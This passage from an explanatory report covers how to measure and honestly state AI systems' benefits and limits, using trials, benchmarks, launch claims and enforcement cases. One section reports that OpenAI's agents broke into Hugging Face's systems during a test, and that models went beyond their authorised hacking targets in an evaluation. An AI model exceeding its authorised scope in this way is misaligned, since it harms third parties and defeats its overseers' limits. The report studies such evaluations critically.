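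To learn what happens when caseworkers use the assistant, the office has to give them case files instead of ready-made questions. Twenty caseworkers could each decide ten old cases with the assistant's help, while the office records whether they gave the assistant the important facts, whether its answer was right, and whether their decision was right. If most mistakes start with missing facts, the supplier could make the assistant ask about household members before it answers. If caseworkers often get the right answer but decide wrongly, shorter answers with the rule quoted underneath might help more. The office should test any such change on new cases, because caseworkers may remember the old ones.

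## Realised benefit compared with doing without the system

Suppose caseworkers decide 87% of cases correctly with the assistant. That may sound like a success, but if they would have decided 90% correctly with the rule book, the assistant has made things worse. A realised benefit is therefore a difference between two states of the world:

benefit = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it − cost of using it.

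The outcome for the office might be a correct payment that arrives on time. The cost includes staff time and the price of the software.

A caseworker can decide a case for the first time only once, so nobody can observe the outcome of the same case both with and without the system. Evaluators have to estimate the missing outcome, called the counterfactual, from other cases. Random assignment is the most reliable way to make those cases comparable, because only chance determines which ones get the system. Evaluators also have to choose a realistic alternative to the system. In the medical-advice trial, for example, people in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home.

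### Minutes saved and minutes lost

The draft press release calls the assistant "time-saving". Suppose that, compared with looking up the rule by hand, a correct answer saves a caseworker 6 minutes and a failure costs 12. Checking takes another 2 minutes each time. If p is the success rate, the average saving per question in minutes is

6p − 12(1 − p) − 2 = 18p − 14.

The assistant breaks even when p = 14/18, or 77.8%.

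| Success rate | What it describes | Minutes saved per question |
|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | The written test | +1.9 |
| 82.3% | The real mix of questions, without time-outs | +0.8 |
| 80.7% | The real mix over a whole day | +0.5 |
| 75.7% | The real mix at peak load | −0.4 |

From its test score, the office would expect to save almost two minutes per question. At peak load, its caseworkers would lose time.

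These results depend heavily on the assumed times. If a correct answer saved 5 minutes instead of 6, the formula would become 17p − 14, and the saving at 82.3% would be almost exactly zero. The peak figure also assumes that a time-out costs as much as a wrong answer, although a time-out leaves the caseworker with nothing to check. At peak, 75.7% of requests get a correct answer, 16.3% get a wrong one and 8% time out. If a time-out costs one minute in total, the average saving is

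0.757 × 6 − 0.163 × 12 − 0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 1 = +0.7 minutes.

The office can't tell whether the assistant saves time on a busy morning until it measures how much caseworker time each kind of failure takes. It should also report wrong decisions separately, because 12 minutes of a caseworker's time is a poor measure of the harm to a family that misses a month's payment.

### Two trials with programmers

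The office might get its 6-minute figure by asking staff how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason not to rely on such estimates. In this METR trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each developer could use AI for.

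Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%, even though the researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had reported for each task.

The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. This matters because AI can increase the number of lines of code or submissions without increasing useful work. A developer might write wordier code, for example, or split one task into three.

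The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues said at the time that later models might well speed up the same developers. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

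| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR calls the data unreliable for a more serious reason. A growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

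Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. The trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI. If those were the slowest tasks, leaving them out would make working without AI look faster than it was.

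Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection worse.

METR can't recover the missing tasks from its data. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much they might matter. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The overall estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the work was missing and would have shown unusually large gains. TFD chose assumptions to favour a large speedup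 and says that this method cannot truly correct for selection.

Partly from talking to participants, METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That seems likely, but the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much more.

### From code written to software used

An observational study avoids this recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. Submissions per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

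AI may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to estimate the effect of other changes at the company. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came as soon as developers started using AI, and the rest grew as they used it more. The second part is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more just from writing more code.

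This increase cost the company money and affected code review. By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool, Claude Code. That is about $37 for each pull request above the early-2025 average, or $61 if AI raised output by a factor of only 1.46. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

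He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines, which is evidence against splitting. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure misses many defects. The researchers acknowledge that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output closer to the point where people use it. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the study's estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

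| Measure | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could use these results to claim a 180% increase based on commits or a 30% increase based on releases. The second figure is more relevant to customers, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the software. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. MIT Sloan's September summary of the work reports no corresponding increase in downloads or user reviews.

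Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a bottleneck. Developers can write code faster with AI, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect can be. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted coding and H the amount of human work that follows it, both starting at 1 and equally important. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Output is then

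(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited coding, output could not rise by more than 26%. Similarly, faster answers in the benefits office won't get families paid sooner if every decision waits a week for a supervisor's signature.

Neither study can fully separate the effect of AI from the reasons people adopt it. A developer who adopts an AI tool in the week they start an ambitious project would probably have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues reduce this risk by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. He and colleagues checked that adopters' output was not already rising faster before they adopted. But such checks can't rule out a change that began at the same time as adoption. Under other standard methods, He and colleagues' estimate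 of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, so they are more confident in its direction than in its size.

The marketplace figures are even weaker evidence, because they don't compare adopters with non-adopters. Total use might have fallen without AI, or new apps might need more than three months to find an audience. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use. They therefore don't show that AI coding tools bring no benefit, but they are a good reason not to treat more code as a benefit in itself.

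### When a trial finds no difference

A claim about harm also needs a comparison. Someone might be able to learn a dangerous laboratory technique from websites and videos, so the claim depends on how much AI adds to those sources. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants spent up to eight weeks on tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

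Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This doesn't establish that the models didn't help, because the interval is compatible with their reducing success by three quarters or making it more than two and a half times as likely.

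The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, much higher than the rates they observed. At the success rate they observed without the models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true success rate were 6% both with and without the models, a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate.

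Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. More participants with models than without succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants with models than without reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers combined data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range gives some reason to doubt a very large effect for these models and these users, but it doesn't exclude a doubling.

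The trial provides much weaker evidence about newer models or more skilled users. Participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

A result like this would be reason enough not to advertise a product as helpful. But to claim that the models add no serious risk, a developer needs a confidence interval that excludes any increase large enough to matter, not just a difference that isn't statistically significant. The developer should decide how large an increase would matter before the trial.

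### A benefit in breast screening

The MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening set such a limit. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

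The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that these cancers are typically more aggressive and that their frequency is a central measure of how well screening works. Under the protocol, AI-supported screening would count as no worse if the confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it stayed below 1.20. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening narrowly met this standard.

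Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant increase in false positives. These results support the claim that the Swedish programme could screen women with much less work for radiologists, find more cancers at screening, and keep any increase in interval cancers below the agreed limit.

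The trial supports this claim well because the researchers compared AI with the service that women would otherwise have received, rather than with no screening or a single radiologist. They chose an outcome that matters to patients and followed the women long enough to measure it. They also tested the software together with the radiologists who used it, so the result includes the effect of any mistakes the radiologists made with its advice. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, so a hospital with another version would need evidence that it performs as well.

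The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% difference as a reduction due to AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

The increase in cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found after the two years, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, so finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because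 most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give stronger evidence.

The benefit also depends on whether the AI replaces a radiologist or is added to one. In another trial the review describes, AI replaced one of two radiologists and the number of cancers found hardly changed. In a Korean study, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, adding AI raised the detection rate by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it, because the three were designed to answer different questions.

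### A trial in the benefits office

The benefits office could run a similar comparison on a smaller scale. A computer could randomly assign each incoming request to the assistant or the rule book before a caseworker reads it, so that nobody could hold back the requests they most wanted help with. The office would record the total time spent on each request, including later corrections. An expert who didn't know which method the caseworker had used would then check the decision.

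Suppose the time per request has a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 0.8 minutes, the office would need about 2,450 requests in each group. It should also set a limit on extra mistakes. If 10% of decisions are wrong now and the office will accept an increase of less than two percentage points, it would need about 3,500 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that an assistant that adds no mistakes stays within the limit. Both figures treat requests as independent, so the office would need more requests if results varied a lot between caseworkers.

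Caseworkers may also learn a rule from the assistant and apply it to later requests they handle without it, which would make the measured benefit too small. The office could avoid this by assigning each caseworker to only one method, but then differences between caseworkers would make the result less precise.

Saving 0.8 minutes per request frees about 13 hours per 1,000 requests. Families benefit from those hours only if staff use them to work through the backlog, so the office should also measure how long applicants in each group wait for their money.

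## How narrow results become broad claims

The benefits office could run all these tests well and still describe the results wrongly. In March, its assistant correctly answered 76% of requests within 30 seconds during the busiest hour. If the office called it "76% accurate", readers would think that about a quarter of its answers were wrong, although many of the failures were time-outs. If it called the assistant "reliable", they would expect too much.

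Most such mistakes replace what the evidence covers with something broader. There are six common substitutions.

| What the evidence covers | What the claim covers | How the benefits office might do this |
|---|---|---|
| The tested items | A general ability | It says the assistant "understands benefits law" because it got 885 of 1,000 questions right |
| One model | AI in general | It says "AI can't handle Spanish" because its assistant got 40% of complex Spanish questions wrong |
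| One configuration | The product | It quotes accuracy from a slower, more thorough setting than its staff will use |
| A test date | The present | It quotes March's 76% in May, after the supplier has replaced the model |
| No failure found | Safety | It calls the assistant "secure" because none of 300 published attacks worked |
| An output | A benefit | It calls the assistant "time-saving" because its answers are usually correct |

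None of these requires a false number, so checking the figures won't reveal the problem.

### A launch post and its footnotes

OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra within hours of publishing it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. On an internal hacking test, the score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now lists 5.5%.

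The 11.5% may have been accurate for the configuration OpenAI tested, but it was about twice the product's score. Using the higher score for Sol made the new model, Astra, look less impressive, because Astra's 39.0% on the same test is only 3.4 times that score but seven times the lower one. Companies have more reason to make this mistake in their own favour. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied boosting its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version of the model, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

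The Astra announcement also contains a result that readers could mistake for proof of safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible hacking task. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concludes that users can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". That comparison is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that Astra always stays within its limits. On a different test, with computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, or 1.8% with an extra safeguard.

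Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra with an updated scaffold completes tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as Sol. It then says Astra can do many time-consuming tasks "faster than you can". The speed figure compares two AI products, so it doesn't show whether Astra saves a person any time.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, led to much broader claims. ARC Prize reported 62.7% with its standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It described the scaffold only in a footnote, where it said the changed settings better match real-world use.

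OpenAI's results table puts this 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. In July, OpenAI had argued that the 7.8% understated Sol's ability, because the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves from long games. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The table therefore probably exaggerates the improvement, because it compares the new model under OpenAI's preferred settings with Sol under settings that OpenAI had criticised. However, the 38.3% can't simply replace the 7.8%, because the official score uses different games.

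The comparison with people also became broader as others repeated it. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra had effectively reached human parity "on the benchmark", because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize measured this with the scaffold that preserves reasoning. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, excluding anyone who gave up. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* quotes Kamradt correctly but later extends the claim far beyond the benchmark's set of games, describing Astra as "a system that reaches human parity on novel problem-solving".

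OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the launch of GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence. He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

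Whether the benchmark supports a claim of AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter, as Business Standard reports, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning new games quickly is some evidence of AGI under ARC Prize's definition, at least for games, but very weak evidence under OpenAI's. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It had also said when it released the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

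Some journalists reported the score with its conditions. Buntz (2026) put both results in his launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Business Standard advised including a caveat whenever anyone quotes the 99.9% result.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* made the opposite mistake. It reported warnings from researchers and benchmark creators that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's account of the result doesn't mention any such optimization, and TNW notes that any developer can use the scaffold's features through OpenAI's API. A reader who trusted the article's explanation would probably underestimate Astra.

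### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

Researchers also make broad claims from their own narrow results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested named language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. A database search for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 returned 112,303 candidates. A language model read each candidate's title and abstract, decided whether the paper qualified, and recorded which models the paper tested and whether its conclusion was about those models or AI in general.

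They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts generalise to the whole class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The estimate corrects for the language model's classification errors using 231 papers that the two researchers labelled themselves. One of the researchers directed another language model to settle their disagreements. Among the hand-labelled papers alone, the share was 53.2%.

Generalising also became more common. The odds that an abstract made a claim about the whole class rose by 23% a year (95% confidence interval 19% to 27%). At that rate, if half of abstracts made such a claim in one year, about 55% would a year later and 65% after three years.

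A researcher who finds the same weakness in 20 models from eight companies has some basis for a conclusion about AI in general. But many papers test models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They compared the best model in each paper with the best one on the market at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

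The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a test date, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Other assumptions give median gaps from 3.83 to 14.84 points. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model listed on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. That figure doesn't depend on assumed dates, but researchers who record their test dates may also be more careful to use recent models.

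The models are often old by release date too. In papers from the first months of 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, followed by GPT-4, from March 2023. The audit counts 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025 as having tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others named only "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Some of those papers probably used a newer model. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

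### Claims that are too weak

An old result can make current AI look worse than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini on medical cases without reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Even if the study measured GPT-4o mini accurately, a doctor who reads either sentence in 2026 might not try a much better system.

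Weak settings can also compound. If nine features of a test setup each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, the model would show only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what it could do. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with published scores on SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Their example is much less convincing than the arithmetic because they estimated six of the nine steps from related comparisons, and the three measured steps also involved switching to an older model.

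In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argued that researchers worried about hype had begun to overstate how badly language systems fail. Some cited failures of old models as if they applied to current ones, or treated results on questions designed to defeat a system as evidence about ordinary use. Bowman thought this could damage researchers' credibility with people who could see the systems working, and leave society less prepared for harm from abilities it believed the systems lacked.

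Overclaiming is often the more damaging mistake when someone is deciding whether to deploy a system, since an office that trusts a bad assistant may deny families money. But when the question is whether a model could help someone build a weapon, underestimating it is more dangerous. A researcher usually can't know which decision a reader will make, so exaggerating in either direction "to be safe" doesn't work. Bowman wanted researchers to describe failures as accurately as successes, not to be more optimistic.

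The audit does not show how many negative findings are out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any study with a newer model, and they caution that distance from the best model "is not distance from truth". They expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference (−0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). So the use of outdated models isn't confined to critics of AI. A positive finding from an old model may still hold for newer ones, but its size is probably out of date.

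### METR's 19% and 18%

Both of METR's trials with programmers led to misleading headlines. In the first, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The paper's title limits the result to "early-2025 AI" and "experienced open-source developers". Someone who cites the paper as proof that AI slows programmers down leaves out both limits.

When METR published the second trial in February 2026, some people reported that AI now made developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026) objected in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not claimed this. The 18% was the estimated fall in task time for only ten returning developers, and METR considered it unreliable.

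The headline's arithmetic is also wrong. Someone who needs 18% less time per task can finish 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many tasks in the same hours, a gain of 22%. This would still be a gain in individual tasks, and Bowley notes that the trials did not cover teams working together on commercial products.

Bowley also exaggerates slightly in his correction when he writes that developers "won't work without" AI. Some declined to take part, but others held back only some of their tasks. They did other tasks without AI, which METR needed for its comparison.

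### From the paper to the news and the summary

Most people hear about research through a press release, a news story or, increasingly, a summary by a language model. Each person or program that passes on a result can leave out a condition the result depends on, and later readers may never learn that the condition existed.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) traced how narrow results become broad claims in health research. They compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article did.

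| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release had led to the same number of stories, about 0.40 × 58% + 0.60 × 17% = 33% of the stories would have contained exaggerated advice. Roughly 70% of those would have followed a press release that already contained such advice. Journalists add some exaggeration, but much of it seems to come from the universities.

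The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, which suggests that a university could be more careful without losing publicity. They also measured exaggeration against the journal article, so if an article about GPT-4o mini already concludes that "LLMs fail", a press release that repeats this would count as accurate.

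Language models can widen a claim in the same way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for changes such as a switch from the past tense to the present, which can turn a result ("the treatment reduced pain in these patients") into a claim about patients in general ("the treatment reduces pain"). DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when asked to be accurate.

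In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for language models as for human writers (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds aren't probabilities, so this doesn't mean the models were five times as likely to overgeneralise. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, this odds ratio would imply that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate. Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, but all of them are now old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current models without testing those too.

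### Two enforcement cases

A company that advertises a broader claim than its evidence supports may have to answer to a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The case mostly concerned the first substitution in the table. According to a Federal Register notice (2025), Workado claimed this accuracy "across all types of text" from AI programs. The company also said it had trained the detector on material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. But the complaint alleged that the training data consisted only of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025).

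Even the figure that the FTC used against Workado needs to be stated with its test conditions. The FTC describes the 53% from independent testing as accuracy on general-purpose content, while Inside Global Tech describes the tested content as non-academic text written by AI. If Inside Global Tech is right, 53% is the share of AI-written text that the detector identified, and it doesn't measure how often the detector mislabeled human writing as AI.

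The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to 28 August 2025.

In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General said that an investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate", and that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them.

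Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the advertised rate was false.

To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in no more than 1 in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 300,000 and find none. They would also have to recognise every severe error they read, and hospitals would have to agree with Pieces Technologies about which errors were severe. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those would contain a severe error.

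## Writing what a report does and does not establish

Readers can tell that a claim goes beyond its evidence only if someone has written down what the evidence covers. An evaluator can often do this with a half-page scope statement in the report that lists which claims the results support, under which conditions, and which claims they leave open.

### The parts of a scope statement

| Part | What it prevents |
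|---|---|
| The claim, in one sentence | Readers supplying a broader claim of their own |
| Configuration and test dates | Someone quoting the result for a different version |
| Strata, with counts and intervals | A good average hiding a group that the system serves badly |
| Conditions of the test | Someone applying a result from a quiet server to a busy morning |
| Claims not tested | Readers taking silence as good news |
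| Claims tested but unresolved | Someone citing an unclear result as a pass or a failure |
| Claims that failed their test | A publisher leaving out an unwelcome result |
| Evidence that would extend the claim | Staff repeating an old test when they need a different one |
| Changes that make the result lapse | People quoting an old figure as a current one |

The benefits office should list the untested claims that a reader is likely to infer, which are usually the four in this report and any others the office's publicity suggests. It doesn't need to mention that it has never tested its assistant on tax law or poetry, because readers are unlikely to infer claims about either.

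Each claim lapses for different reasons. If the supplier cuts the number of servers, the office can no longer rely on its figure for busy mornings, but the assistant's accuracy on written questions should stay the same. A new upload filter puts old attack results in doubt. The benefit can shrink even if the assistant doesn't change, because a better-organised rule book would make caseworkers faster without it. A lapsed claim may still be true, but the office has not tested it on the current system.

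### Not tested, inconclusive and absent

A claim is untested if nobody has collected evidence that could count for or against it. A test is inconclusive if its results fit both the claim and its denial. An evaluator can report that something is absent only if the results rule out any amount large enough to matter.

The assistant answered 30 of 50 complex Spanish questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 46% to 72%. If the office requires at least 70% accuracy, the result is inconclusive, because the true rate could be above or below 70%. If it requires 75%, the office can report that the assistant falls short, because the whole interval is below that. If it requires only 45%, the assistant passes, because the whole interval is above it. The report has to state the requirement because the verdict depends on it.

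The same reasoning applies to harmful behaviour. In 300 replayed requests, the assistant never advised anyone to withdraw an application, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%. That is good enough if the office will tolerate 2%. If it will tolerate only one case in 1,000, it would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no such advice.

The phrase "no evidence of" obscures these differences. "We found no evidence that the assistant gives Spanish speakers wrong advice" could be true whether the office had checked 10,000 answers, five or none. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive, whereas the Swedish breast-screening trial ruled out an increase in interval cancers as large as its preset limit.

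*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes a method that records unclear results explicitly. Evaluators first break each broad requirement into criteria they can check against a single response. For a chatbot that advises people during a measles outbreak, "do not increase transmission risk" is too vague to check. One of its criteria is that the chatbot must ask about a person's vaccination status when it doesn't know it. The evaluators then record a pass, a fail or "cannot be determined" for each criterion.

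Experts also weight each criterion by how much harm a failure would do. The evaluators can report coverage, which is the weighted share of the criteria that the test exercised. Suppose the benefits office weights stating the right payment at 3, stating the right deadline at 2 and keeping other people's files private at 5. If its written test checked only payments, its coverage was 3/10, or 30%. Reporting "88.5% correct, on a test that covered 30% of what we require" is much more informative than reporting "88.5% correct" alone.

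The office can raise coverage by leaving criteria off the list. Without the privacy criterion, for example, the same test would have 60% coverage. Hollek and colleagues have domain experts approve the list before testing, which helps prevent this if the experts have no stake in the result.

### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. Princeton University's comment on the draft describes three practices for analysing and reporting results: quantify the uncertainty, share the details and data, and report qualified claims. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the format of the instructions, so an uncertainty interval can be too narrow even when it is calculated correctly.

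The Princeton researchers want NIST to add more qualifications. They say an evaluator who ran a test once should not present the result as evidence of reliable capability. They also want reports to state whether a person will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that helps a person but too low for one that acts alone.

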